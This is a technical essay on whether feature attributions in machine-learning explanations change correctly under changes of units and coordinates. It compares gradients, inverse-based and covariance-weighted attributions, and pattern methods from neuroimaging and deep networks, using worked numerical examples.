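Affine scale invariance comes from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020). The paper's example is a temperature feature, whose attribution should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose predicted electricity demand rises by 5 units per degree Celsius, today is 20 °C and the baseline is 10 °C. Multiplying the change from the baseline by the slope gives an attribution of 10 × 5 = 50. In Fahrenheit, the temperatures are 68 and 50 and the slope is about 2.78, so the attribution is still 18 × 2.78 ≈ 50. Multiplying the raw temperature by the slope instead would give 100 in Celsius and 189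 in Fahrenheit.

Affine scale invariance is score invariance for changes of unit and origin, and it conflicts with coordinate equivariance. When the unit of temperature changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the vector law requires the temperature entry to grow by a factor of 1.8, while affine scale invariance requires it to stay the same. A nonzero entry cannot satisfy both, so choosing between the requirements means first deciding whether an attribution is a displacement or a share.

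*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* proposed a condition called input invariance. The paper defines it broadly, as a requirement that a method mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input, but tests it only with constant shifts. For a shift, A is the identity matrix, so every coordinate-equivariant method is input-invariant. The converse is false, because the gradient does not change under a shift but violates the vector law under a change of units.

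A rule such as "use zeros as the baseline" can pick different pictures in different encodings. In images of digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, an image of zeros is black, but after subtracting 1 from every pixel, an image of zeros is white. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* counts the resulting change in attribution as a failure. The definition of coordinate equivariance transforms the baseline along with the input, so a method does not fail because of a badly written baseline rule. If the rule is built into the software, though, the paper's stricter test is more realistic.

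Sundararajan and colleagues introduced implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for two networks that return equal outputs for all inputs. They argue that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can end at either of two settings that compute the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which one it reached. Both networks take inputs in the same coordinates, whereas coordinate equivariance involves a change of coordinates, which makes f and f̃ different functions of their numerical inputs.

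Neither coordinate equivariance nor implementation invariance implies the other. The gradient is implementation-invariant but not coordinate-equivariant. A method that returned x − x′ multiplied by the number of neurons in the network would be coordinate-equivariant but not implementation-invariant, because networks of different sizes can compute the same function. The two conditions are related at hidden layers, where a change of coordinates produces another implementation of the same function.

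Symmetry equivariance concerns transformations that change the input itself. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider models whose output stays the same under certain transformations. For example, a heartbeat classifier may give the same output when the whole recording shifts in time, in which case the attribution should shift with the recording. They score a method by the average cosine similarity between the attribution of the transformed input and the transformed attribution of the original input. Their framework needs data with some spatial or temporal structure, which excludes tabular data.

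Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, borrow a distinction from physics between passive transformations, which change the coordinate system, and active transformations, which move the object. We know without any experiment that a protein folds the same way whichever axes a chemist uses to describe it. The claim that it also folds the same way when someone rotates it in the laboratory is empirical, and could be false if gravity affected folding.

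Coordinate equivariance implies symmetry equivariance for a model with an exact symmetry. If f(Px) = f(x) for all x, then the rewritten model f̃(z) = f(P⁻¹z) is simply f, and the vector law becomes φ(Px, f) = Pφ(x, f). If the method uses a baseline, P must be applied to the baseline as well. The converse does not hold, because symmetry equivariance places no condition on models without a symmetry. Symmetry equivariance also does not rule out gradients in the usual cases. Shifting an image or reordering the nodes of a graph only permutes the features, and the inverse of a permutation matrix is its transpose, so gradients, which follow the covector law, also satisfy the vector law.

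### The argument from units

Villar and colleagues make a general argument that methods should be exactly equivariant to passive transformations, which are changes to the units, origin and axes that anyone recording data must choose. These choices play no part in the process that produced the data, so a result that changes with them depends partly on who recorded the data.

The dependence of attributions on how features are represented is also a practical worry. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, show that binning age or changing how race is encoded can change SHAP's attributions, and that somebody could exploit this to hide discrimination. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), binning a feature changed the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases but materially changed the SHAP attribution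 in a large majority of cases. Coordinate equivariance does not cover binning, which loses information and so is not an invertible change of coordinates, but the example shows that an ordinary decision about data preparation can change an explanation far more than it changes the predictions.

The argument from units supports only part of the requirement. It shows that an attribution should change predictably when the units change. The gradient does this, because anyone who knows the old gradient and the new units can compute the new gradient. The argument gives no reason to prefer the vector law to the covector law or to score invariance.

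The argument also applies only to choices that are conventions. Kilometres and metres describe the same quantity, but a weighted sum of age and income is a new quantity. Villar and colleagues reserve the word "vector" for lists of numbers that share a unit and rotate when the axes rotate, such as a velocity, and note that a generic list of features usually isn't one. For a table of personal data, then, the argument covers shifts and rescalings but not rotations.

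### Hidden layers and Wentworth's rank argument

The case for allowing mixtures is much stronger inside a network, because nobody chose what the coordinates of a hidden layer stand for. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the hidden activations h of trained networks by an invertible matrix D and the next layer's weights W by its inverse. This leaves the output unchanged, since WD⁻¹Dh = Wh.

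In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, all predicted classes stayed the same and no class score changed by more than about 0.000015. But the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden activations, a common measure of how similarly a network represents two inputs, changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists averaged 0.72, or roughly eight shared neighbours out of ten. The overlap was almost the same in a convolutional network for small photographs.

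*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard technical conditions, the final hidden layers of any two models that behave identically differ only by an invertible affine map. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) concludes that a quantity computed from hidden activations can be a property of the model's function only if it stays the same under coordinate changes that preserve that function.

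The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth took this line of thought to its limit by allowing nonlinear changes in every layer. His argument runs as follows:

1. Treat the network as a chain of states in which layer i computes xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ).
2. Rewrite any state with a smooth, reversible map gᵢ, and undo the rewriting in the next layer. The layers on either side become gᵢ ∘ fᵢ₋₁ and fᵢ ∘ gᵢ⁻¹, and the network as a whole computes what it did before.
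3. Require an interpretation to give the same meaning to the same structure in every such description.
4. Close to a given point, a layer is approximately its Jacobian J. Rewriting the layer's input and output turns J into BJA⁻¹, where A and B can be any invertible matrices.
5. By choosing A and B, one can turn J into any other matrix of the same shape and rank. The rank is therefore the only local property that all descriptions share.

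The Jacobian J with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) has singular values 3 and 0.5. Changing coordinates with A = J and B = I turns it into the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1. This removes the difference between the strong and weak directions and preserves only the rank, which is 2.

The rank carries some information. If a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has a Jacobian of rank 22 throughout, it may compute its outputs from a summary of only 22 numbers. Step 5 considers one layer at a time, but across several layers, a change of coordinates also preserves the ranks of products of Jacobians. Two successive layers of rank 1 may together pass on one number or none, and a change of coordinates cannot turn one case into the other.

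Coordinate changes also preserve some structure beyond a single point. Wentworth gives the example of a function from five values to five values with only two distinct outputs. If three inputs share one output and two share the other, no relabelling can change the split to four and one. For smooth functions, the corresponding structure is the shape of the set of inputs with a given output, such as whether it is a line or a circle.

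Wentworth thought that sparsity, where each part of a layer affects only a few parts of the next, ought to matter, so he did not conclude that interpretability should restrict itself to ranks and shapes. But if every change of coordinates is allowed, sparsity means nothing, because one can always find coordinates in which a layer looks sparse. Something therefore has to limit the allowed changes, and he suggested the data, the random distribution from which training starts, and the training process as possible sources of that limit.

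The argument has a similar effect for attributions. Any nonzero gradient becomes (1, 0, …, 0) in suitable coordinates, so if we can choose coordinates freely, no feature's attribution number is a fact about the model. This limit applies only to invariant numbers, not to equivariant objects. For instance, the input changes that J maps to zero form a subspace that contains the same changes in any coordinates, although the numbers describing it differ. Coordinate equivariance requires attributions to change with the coordinates in this known way, so it can hold even where very little is invariant.

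### Objections from privileged features and privileged bases

One objection to requiring equivariance for inputs is that some input coordinates are better than others. People want to know whether their income or their age led to a refusal, and an explanation in terms of mixtures of the two would be useless to them. Wentworth makes the same point about images, where it matters which pixels are close together and an arbitrary transformation would destroy that information.

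This objection is partly right, but there is often more than one privileged description. Image files commonly store brightness and two colour differences instead of red, green and blue, and a company could record either hours or delay for its deliveries. A person can also insist on reading the final explanation in terms of income and age and still want a method whose answer does not depend on the coordinates the computer used. The objection does show that, for named features, equivariance under mixtures is a useful safeguard rather than something that follows from the meaning of an explanation.

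A related objection applies inside the network, where activation functions can single out a basis. The usual activation function, ReLU, sets each neuron's negative values to zero. Rotating (1, −1) by 45° and then applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0), but applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which rotates to (0.71, 0.71). According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only linear changes compatible with ReLU are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. The paper suggests that this might justify interpreting neurons individually.

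Other parts of a network allow more freedom. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes information between layers in a vector called the residual stream. Within each layer, it compares positions in the text by taking products of two other vectors, called queries and keys.

| Place in the network | Linear changes that the weights can absorb |
| --- | --- |
| Neurons with ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling |
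| Residual stream (with RMSNorm) | rotations |
| Queries and keys | any invertible map, if the keys change by its inverse transpose |

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* gives the row for the residual stream. RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, restricts the changes to rotations. Yao and colleagues derive the row for queries and keys, which holds for ordinary dot-product attention. They argue that an analysis must ignore every difference the architecture makes irrelevant, and may ignore others too.

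Even where ReLU fixes the axes, it does not fix their scale. Doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient with respect to that neuron. A ranking of hidden neurons by gradient is therefore arbitrary despite the privileged basis.

Training can privilege a basis even when the architecture does not. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why some of them nevertheless become special in trained models. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that normalises its updates separately for each dimension. Anthropic, where they did the work, reports that they confidently ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision. *Adam optimizer causes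 privileged basis in transformer* explains how Adam could have this effect. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and undoes the rotation, plain stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

So the basis can be a real fact about a trained network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that such a fact concerns one set of parameters and the procedure that produced them, not the function the network computes. Before drawing a more general conclusion, a researcher should check that the same geometry appears in other training runs. It seems right that an engineer repairing one network can use its basis, while someone who wants to explain the function it computes should not rely on it.

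A different objection grants that the answers vary with the coordinates and denies that this is a fault. An example in Roger Penrose's *The Road to Reality*, retold in *The second fundamental confusion of calculus*, has the new coordinates X = x and Y = x + y. Although X equals x, the derivatives differ:

∂f/∂X = ∂f/∂x − ∂f/∂y

The derivative with respect to x keeps y fixed, while the derivative with respect to X keeps x + y fixed. Likewise, in the delivery example, an extra kilometre costs €3 if hours stay fixed and €3.10 if delay stays fixed. These are correct answers to different questions. Physicists avoid the ambiguity by writing the fixed variable as a subscript. Oregon State University's *Partial Derivatives* recommends teaching this notation because thermodynamics depends on it.

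The objection is a good defence of the gradient, whose entries change for a reason and exactly according to the covector law. But it also shows that a single entry means little to someone who doesn't know what the other features are, which makes a gradient awkward to present as a heatmap or a list of reasons.

The vector law does not have this problem. The entry for a new feature zᵢ is row i of A times the old attribution, so it depends on how zᵢ is defined but not on how the other features are defined. The distance entry of the delivery trip is 10 whether the trip is described with hours or with delay, while the distance entry of the gradient changes. This is a better argument for the vector law than the appeal to units, but it only helps if the user wants to know about a displacement.

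### Taking a basis from the data and the gradients

One way to answer Wentworth is to derive the coordinates from the network's behaviour. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposed an "interaction basis" to remove some of the freedom that lets many parameter settings perform equally well. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) turned it into a practical method that works backwards from the last layer and processes each layer in two steps.

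The first step takes the activations h that the layer produces on a data set and subtracts their mean. It then finds their principal components (the perpendicular directions along which they vary most), drops directions with almost no variation, and rescales the rest so that the covariance matrix becomes the identity. Statisticians call this whitening. Describing the layer by Ah instead of h would change the whitened activations by at most a rotation.

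The second step removes the rotation. Bushnaq and colleagues compute the Jacobian from this layer to the next at every data point and stack these Jacobians into one tall matrix. They use its input-side singular vectors as the new axes, drop axes whose singular values are close to zero, and scale the others by their singular values. Rotating the whitened activations would rotate these singular vectors too, so the coordinates along them stay the same, except that their signs can flip and axes with equal singular values are not uniquely determined.

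In Wentworth's setting, singular values had no meaning because a change of coordinates could turn 3 and 0.5 into 1 and 1. Here the scale comes from the data, and a large singular value means that a typical variation in the activations has a large effect on the next layer. Some convention remains, because the method centres and aligns the last layer's activations without rescaling them, so the result still depends on the scale of the final outputs.

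The method worked on small problems. In a transformer trained on modular addition and a network trained on small photographs, Bushnaq and colleagues found features that were more relevant to the computation and interacted more sparsely than principal components. But in two language models, GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, the interactions stayed fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret. This may be because a basis can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions. If a language model represents more features than that in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, no basis can separate them.

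Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, allow for more directions than dimensions and choose a new inner product instead of a new basis. The ordinary Euclidean inner product of two directions, dᵢᵀdⱼ, becomes dᵢᵀAᵀAdⱼ when the activations change from h to Ah, so whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the description. They collect the directions that the network uses into the columns of a matrix D and define

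⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dⱼ

When D changes to AD, the factors of A cancel and the value stays the same. Whether this invariance is needed depends on which changes of coordinates are allowed. Hu and colleagues allow any invertible A by rewriting the rest of the network as a new function. If the rest of the network has to keep its architecture, the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm allows only rotations, which already preserve the Euclidean inner product.

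The Lipschitz ratios used to measure stability have the same weakness, because they also rely on Euclidean lengths. If an attribution obeys the vector law, then in the coordinates z = Ax + b the ratio for two inputs x and y becomes

‖A(φ(x, f) − φ(y, f))‖ / ‖A(x − y)‖

The new ratio is at most the old ratio multiplied by the condition number of A, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A finite Lipschitz constant therefore stays finite under every invertible linear change of coordinates, but a threshold such as "at most 5" is meaningful only when the coordinates are specified.

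## Why inverse-based attributions are equivariant

The vector law suits an attribution that is a displacement of the input. A natural way to get such a displacement from a model is to start with a change in its outputs and find a change in the input that would produce it. Attributions computed this way are called inverse-based.

Nobody seems to have published a proof that an inverse-based attribution is both equivariant and stable. The closest work on equivariance is *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, in which Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026) argue that any reasonable inverse of a network should commute with changes of coordinates. They use their inverse to generate images, not to explain predictions. Equivariance can be proved in a few lines of linear algebra, but stability requires extra conditions.

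### Transpose and inverse

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies a signal q at the output by the transpose of the Jacobian, which gives Jᵀq, whereas an inverse multiplies a change in the outputs, Δy, by J⁻¹.

Suppose the delivery model has a second output, the trip's emissions in kilograms, equal to 1 × kilometres + 1 × hours. The Jacobian then has the rows (3, 2) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −2) and (−1, 3). Compared with no trip at all, a trip of 10 kilometres and one hour changes the outputs by (32, 11). Sending this change back in the two ways gives

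J⁻¹(32, 11) = (10, 1)

Jᵀ(32, 11) = (107, 75)

The inverse recovers the trip. The 107 from the transpose is meaningless because it adds two quantities with different units, 3 euros per kilometre times 32 euros and 1 kilogram per kilometre times 11 kilograms. The transpose should be applied to output prices rather than output changes. With a carbon tax of €0.10 per kilogram, q is (1, 0.1) and Jᵀq is (3.1, 2.1), which is the cost in euros of an extra kilometre and an extra hour, including the tax. These numbers are useful, but they are sensitivities rather than attributions.

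If J stretches a direction by a factor of 3, Jᵀ multiplies a signal in that direction by 3 when mapping it back, while J⁻¹ divides it by 3. The two agree on every signal only if J is a rotation or a reflection.

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, makes the same distinction for hidden layers: backpropagation follows the right connections but does not estimate the earlier layer's state. Method names can obscure this distinction. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) sends the activation of one channel in an image network back through transposed Jacobians and rescales the result with learned normalisation layers. It never inverts a Jacobian, so the proof below does not apply to it. The proof also does not apply to the "semantic pullbacks" of *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*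 (2025), which approximate an average of such backward passes around the input and soften the on/off switching of units like ReLU.

### The square case

Let the model have as many outputs as inputs and an invertible Jacobian J at x. The attribution for an output change Δy is a = J⁻¹Δy. In new coordinates z = Ax + b:

1. The rewritten model first converts z back to x, so by the chain rule its Jacobian is JA⁻¹.
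2. Inverting a product reverses the order of its factors, so the new inverse is AJ⁻¹.
3. The predictions are the same in both descriptions, so Δy is too. The new attribution is therefore AJ⁻¹Δy = Aa.

This is the vector law. The same first step shows that backpropagation obeys the covector law, since the transpose of JA⁻¹ is (A⁻¹)ᵀJᵀ. For the delivery:

| Coordinates | Inverse applied to (32, 11) | Transpose applied to (32, 11) |
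| --- | --- | --- |
| kilometres, hours | (10, 1) | (107, 75) |
| metres, hours | (10,000, 1) | (0.107, 75) |
| kilometres, delay | (10, 0.5) | (110.75, 75) |

Inverse-based attributions don't depend on the coordinates used inside the network. Suppose two layers have Jacobians J₁ and J₂, and an invertible matrix D changes the coordinates of the activations between them. The Jacobians become DJ₁ and J₂D⁻¹, and their inverses are J₁⁻¹D⁻¹ and DJ₂⁻¹, so D⁻¹ and D cancel when the inverses are multiplied. A change of output units also cancels, because it changes Δy along with J. An exact inverse can therefore be applied backward through a network one layer at a time without depending on any of the hidden conventions that Wentworth worried about.

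For a linear model, inverting the whole output change returns the whole input change, whatever the weights are, so the (10, 1) in the first row describes the trip and contains no information about the model. Learning something about the model requires inverting only part of the output change. For example, an extra €1 with emissions held fixed gives J⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −1), a trip that is one kilometre longer and one hour shorter. In metres this becomes (1,000, −1), as equivariance requires.

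But that answer depends on the other output. If the model predicted paid working time, equal to the hours, instead of emissions, the attribution for an extra €1 would be (⅓, 0). An entry of the gradient depends on which other features stay fixed. An inverse avoids this, but its attribution for one output depends on which other outputs stay fixed.

### Finite changes and invertible networks

If the model F is nonlinear, J⁻¹ is exact only for small changes. For larger changes, one can invert F itself to find the preimage of an output y, which is the input F⁻¹(y) that produces it. Preimages are equivariant under any invertible change of coordinates z = g(x), including nonlinear ones. The rewritten model is F ∘ g⁻¹ and its inverse is g ∘ F⁻¹, so the new preimage is g applied to the old one.

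Converting a difference between preimages to new coordinates generally requires the starting point as well as the difference. A rise in income from €20,000 to €40,000 adds 0.69 to log income, but a rise from €100,000 to €120,000 adds only 0.18. For an affine change g(x) = Ax + b, the starting point doesn't matter, because b cancels and g(x₁) − g(x₂) = A(x₁ − x₂). Differences of any size then transform by the vector law.

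A model may have an inverse even if there is no formula for it. *Derivatives and inverse of a linear-nonlinear multi-layer spatial vision model* (2016) computes the inverse by starting at an input whose output is known and integrating the inverse Jacobian, J⁻¹, along a path to the desired output. The paper requires the Jacobian to be invertible everywhere. With two or more input variables, this guarantees only a local inverse, because the path can end at one of several inputs with the same output. For instance, the function (eˣ¹ cos x₂, eˣ¹ sin x₂) has an invertible Jacobian at every point but has the same value when x₂ increases by 2π.

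Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, made preimages into an explanation. Their classifier consists of an invertible network T, which turns the input into features t, and an ordinary linear classifier on those features. The network is invertible because of how its blocks work. Each block splits its input into halves x₁ and x₂ and computes

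y₁ = x₂ + H(x₁), y₂ = x₁

where H can be any continuous function whose output has the same shape as its input. To undo the block, one reads x₁ off from y₂ and subtracts H(x₁) from y₁, so H itself never needs an inverse. Zhuang and colleagues trained a network of 110 layers on small photographs and reconstructed the inputs from the features with an error of around 10⁻⁶.

To explain why the classifier chose class i over class j, they find the nearest point on the boundary between the two classes, measured in feature space:

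t* = t − w(w·t + c)/‖w‖²

Here w is the difference between the two classes' weights and c is the difference between their biases. The explanation is T⁻¹(t) − T⁻¹(t*), the input minus a version of it on the boundary between the two classes. As a handwritten 8 moves toward the boundary with 3, its left half fades, and as a 7 moves toward the boundary with 2, it gains a line at the bottom.

The proof applies here because rewriting the input in different affine coordinates changes T but not the features, so t and t* stay the same and their preimages both move with the coordinates. The same is not true of coordinates in feature space, because "nearest" refers to Euclidean distance between features. Doubling some of the features and halving their weights in the linear classifier would leave every prediction the same but could change t*.

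Zhuang and colleagues also compute an importance score, |∇f(x*) ⊙ (x − x*)|, where ∇f is the gradient, x* is the borderline input and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A change of unit multiplies one factor and divides the other by the same number, so this score is score-invariant and does not obey the vector law. On simulated data with three informative features out of ten, both this score and a random forest identified the right three.

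### The pseudo-inverse and the meaning of "smallest"

Most models that people want explained have far fewer outputs than inputs. With a single output, whose gradient is g, the equation g·a = 1 has infinitely many solutions: many different input changes raise the output by 1. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, write the solutions as

a = u/(g·u)

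for any vector u with g·u ≠ 0. Each choice of u is a different inverse.

The Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse picks the shortest solution, which points along the gradient:

a = g/(gᵀg)

If g = (3, 4), then gᵀg = 25 and the pseudo-inverse gives a = (0.12, 0.16), which satisfies 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. Switching feature 1 from centimetres to millimetres multiplies its value by 10 and reduces its gradient to 0.3. Then gᵀg is 16.09 and the pseudo-inverse gives about (0.019, 0.249), but equivariance requires (1.2, 0.16).

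Both vectors are arithmetically correct, since 0.3 × 1.2 + 4 × 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.019 + 4 × 0.249 both equal 1 (up to rounding). They differ because the change of unit changes which vector is shortest. A one-centimetre step in feature 1 has length 1 in the old coordinates and 10 in the new ones, so the pseudo-inverse now puts nearly all of the change into feature 2.

The pseudo-inverse is still equivariant under rotations and a common rescaling of all features, because these don't change which vectors are shorter than others. For a general A, it obeys the vector law only if g is an eigenvector of AᵀA. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) notes the corresponding problem for generative models, where the minimum-norm choice among equivalent parameter settings need not transform correctly.

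One repair is to choose a metric, which is a way of measuring length, in one set of coordinates and convert it whenever the coordinates change. If the squared length of d is dᵀMd, then M becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀMA⁻¹ in the new coordinates. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) gives this rule alongside those for vectors and covectors. In the example, M starts as the identity and becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 1/100 and 1. The shortest solution under this metric is (1.2, 0.16). The pseudo-inverse isn't equivariant because it resets M to the identity in every coordinate system.

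Ehrlich and colleagues face the same choice in nonlinear networks. They extend the model's outputs f(x) with a second list q(x), which contains the information that the model discards, so that the combination G(x) = (f(x), q(x)) is invertible. They define the inverse of y as the input with output y that has the smallest ‖G(x)‖. An earlier definition, by Gofer and Gilboa, minimizes ‖x‖ instead and so depends directly on the input coordinates.

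In the example with gradient (3, 4), let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and q(x) = −4x₁ + 3x₂. For an output of 1, ‖G(x)‖ is smallest when q(x) = 0, which again gives (0.12, 0.16). After multiplying feature 1 by 10, the same q becomes −0.4z₁ + 3z₂, and setting it to zero gives (1.2, 0.16). Choosing a new q perpendicular to the gradient in the new coordinates would instead give (0.019, 0.249). The choice of q therefore plays the role of the metric, and Ehrlich and colleagues' inverse is equivariant, even for curved coordinates, provided that q transforms with the coordinates.

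Their networks have such an inverse by construction. Each block splits its input into a part x₀ that it passes on and a part x₁ that it discards:

y = x₀ ⊙ s(x₁) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are small networks, and s is always positive. To compute the inverse, a third network predicts x₁ from y, and the formula then gives x₀ exactly. With an image generator, this inverse can produce a face from a classifier's 40 attribute values. Ehrlich and colleagues state, however, that an existing classifier may not satisfy their conditions, and that the guarantees then hold for the network trained to imitate it. In that case, an attribution built on this inverse would explain the imitating network, not the original classifier.

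### Letting the data set the scale

Carrying a metric along requires somebody to remember which coordinates came first, and to justify measuring length in those. The covariance matrix S of the data avoids both problems. Use it to measure how unusual an input change d is, by dᵀS⁻¹d. With uncorrelated features, this is the sum of the squared changes, each counted in standard deviations. Minimising it subject to gᵀd = 1 gives

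a = Sg / (gᵀSg)

The numerator obeys the vector law, because the factor Aᵀ in the new covariance ASAᵀ cancels the (A⁻¹)ᵀ in the new gradient and leaves ASg. The denominator stays the same:

gᵀA⁻¹ · ASAᵀ · (A⁻¹)ᵀg = gᵀSg

The new attribution is therefore Aa, which proves the vector law for every invertible A, including those that mix features. The formula does not invert S, so it still works if some features are redundant, as long as gᵀSg is not zero.

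Suppose both features in the example are uncorrelated and start with variance 1. Multiplying feature 1 by 10 raises its variance to 100, so Sg is (100 × 0.3, 4) = (30, 4) and gᵀSg is 9 + 16 = 25.

| Features | Gradient | Pseudo-inverse | With the covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, x₂ | (3, 4) | (0.12, 0.16) | (0.12, 0.16) |
| 10x₁, x₂ | (0.3, 4) | (0.019, 0.249) | (1.2, 0.16) |

A common practice is to divide every feature by its standard deviation before taking the pseudo-inverse, then convert back afterwards. This has the same effect as keeping only the diagonal of S, so it satisfies the vector law for changes of unit but not for mixtures such as delay. Statisticians also often add a constant to the diagonal of S to stabilize an estimate from few data. This breaks the vector law even for changes of unit, because the constant does not change with them.

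The repair is an old idea in other fields. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) criticises theories in which synapses follow partial derivatives, and shows that multiplying these derivatives by an inverse metric gives them the right units and the right behaviour under a change of parameters. Here S takes the place of the inverse metric. The natural gradient works similarly in neural network training, and according to *Same Function, Different Gradients*, the same condition applies: the result is independent of the coordinates only if the metric is converted correctly. A covariance computed from the data rewritten in the new coordinates meets this condition automatically.

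### Patterns and filters in neuroscience

The formula has a second reading. For a linear output y = gᵀx, the vector Sg contains the covariance of each feature with y, and gᵀSg is the variance of y. Entry i of the attribution is therefore

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, y) / Var(y)

which is the slope one gets by regressing feature i on the output. It is the amount by which feature i typically differs between inputs whose outputs differ by 1.

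Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) recommended this quantity to brain researchers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, building on earlier work by Parra and others. Their reason was unrelated to units. Researchers train linear classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing, for example imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. Many then read large weights as a sign that the corresponding brain area is involved. Haufe and colleagues warn that this reading could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

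In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best way to isolate the brain signal is to subtract channel 2 from channel 1, so the weights are (1, −1). The second weight is as large in magnitude as the first, even though channel 2 contains no brain signal. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter because they extract the signal. They contrast the filter with the pattern, which describes where the signal appears and is (1, 0) in this example.

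In another of their examples, two classes have the means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel 1 differs between them. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the covariance matrix within each class has the rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The optimal classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it gives twice as much weight to channel 2, which has no class information on its own. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone, so ignoring channel 2 would be a mistake.

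With equally common classes, the difference in means adds 2.25 to the variance of channel 1, so S has the rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Then

Sg = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

gᵀSg = 2.67

and the attribution is (1, 0).

For several outputs at once, the formula becomes

SJᵀ(JSJᵀ)⁻¹

and the proof goes through unchanged, because SJᵀ turns into ASJᵀ and JSJᵀ stays the same. If J is square and invertible, S cancels and J⁻¹ is left, so the ordinary inverse is a special case. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* uses this special case to obtain patterns by inverting a square matrix of filters, with no covariance needed.

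Neuroscientists routinely apply the general formula. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses it to find the brain areas that contributed to decoding speech. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it to remove weight that a decoder had placed on irrelevant areas to cancel noise. Both papers then take absolute values. This is harmless when units change, but it breaks the vector law when features are mixed, because the signs determine whether two contributions add or cancel.

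### Patterns in deep networks

Kindermans and colleagues applied the distinction to neural networks. They treat a neuron's input as a signal, which varies with the neuron's output, plus a distractor, which the neuron's weights cancel. Their two-feature example has a signal along (1, 0) and a distractor along (1, 1), and the weights are again (1, −1). If the distractor changes direction, the weights must change direction too to keep cancelling it, even if the signal stays the same.

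Other methods also fail on this example. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, which are meant to show what a neuron detected, reduce to the plain gradient for a linear model and return (1, −1). Gradient times input returns (y + ε, −ε), where y is the signal and ε the distractor. The distractor cancels in the sum but not in the individual entries, which may explain why gradient-times-input heatmaps look noisy.

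Kindermans and colleagues require that subtracting the estimated signal from the input x leave a remainder uncorrelated with the neuron's output y. Many estimates satisfy this. The simplest is the linear estimate ay, for which *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) gives the condition cov(x, y) = a cov(y, y). Solving for a gives each neuron's pattern, cov(x, y)/var(y).

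PatternNet sends the output back through the network with these patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution uses each weight multiplied by the corresponding pattern entry. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes software that can switch between the two methods by changing only the parameters of the backward pass. The two methods still return different kinds of quantity.

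With linear patterns, PatternNet satisfies the vector law even in a deep network. A change of input coordinates doesn't change any neuron's output, so each first-layer pattern Cov(x, y)/Var(y) is multiplied by A, and the patterns in later layers stay the same. The backward pass ends in a weighted sum of first-layer patterns, so its result is also multiplied by A. This assumes that the patterns are relearned from the transformed data. For PatternAttribution, a change of unit multiplies the pattern entry and divides the weight by the same factor, so their product is score-invariant instead. In a linear model, the entries of PatternAttribution also add up to the output.

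However, PatternNet treats neurons separately and adds up the results, so it does not invert the whole network. For example, suppose a network has one feature x, two hidden neurons that each copy it, and an output that adds the two copies. When x = 3, the output is 6. PatternNet divides the 6 equally between the neurons, and each neuron passes 3 back to the input, for a total of 6, twice the true value of x. So an attribution can obey the vector law without being an input change that would produce the output.

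Kindermans and colleagues tested their theory on VGG-16, where learned directions captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the weights did. They conclude that much of the computation in real networks cancels distractors, which is when weights and patterns differ most.

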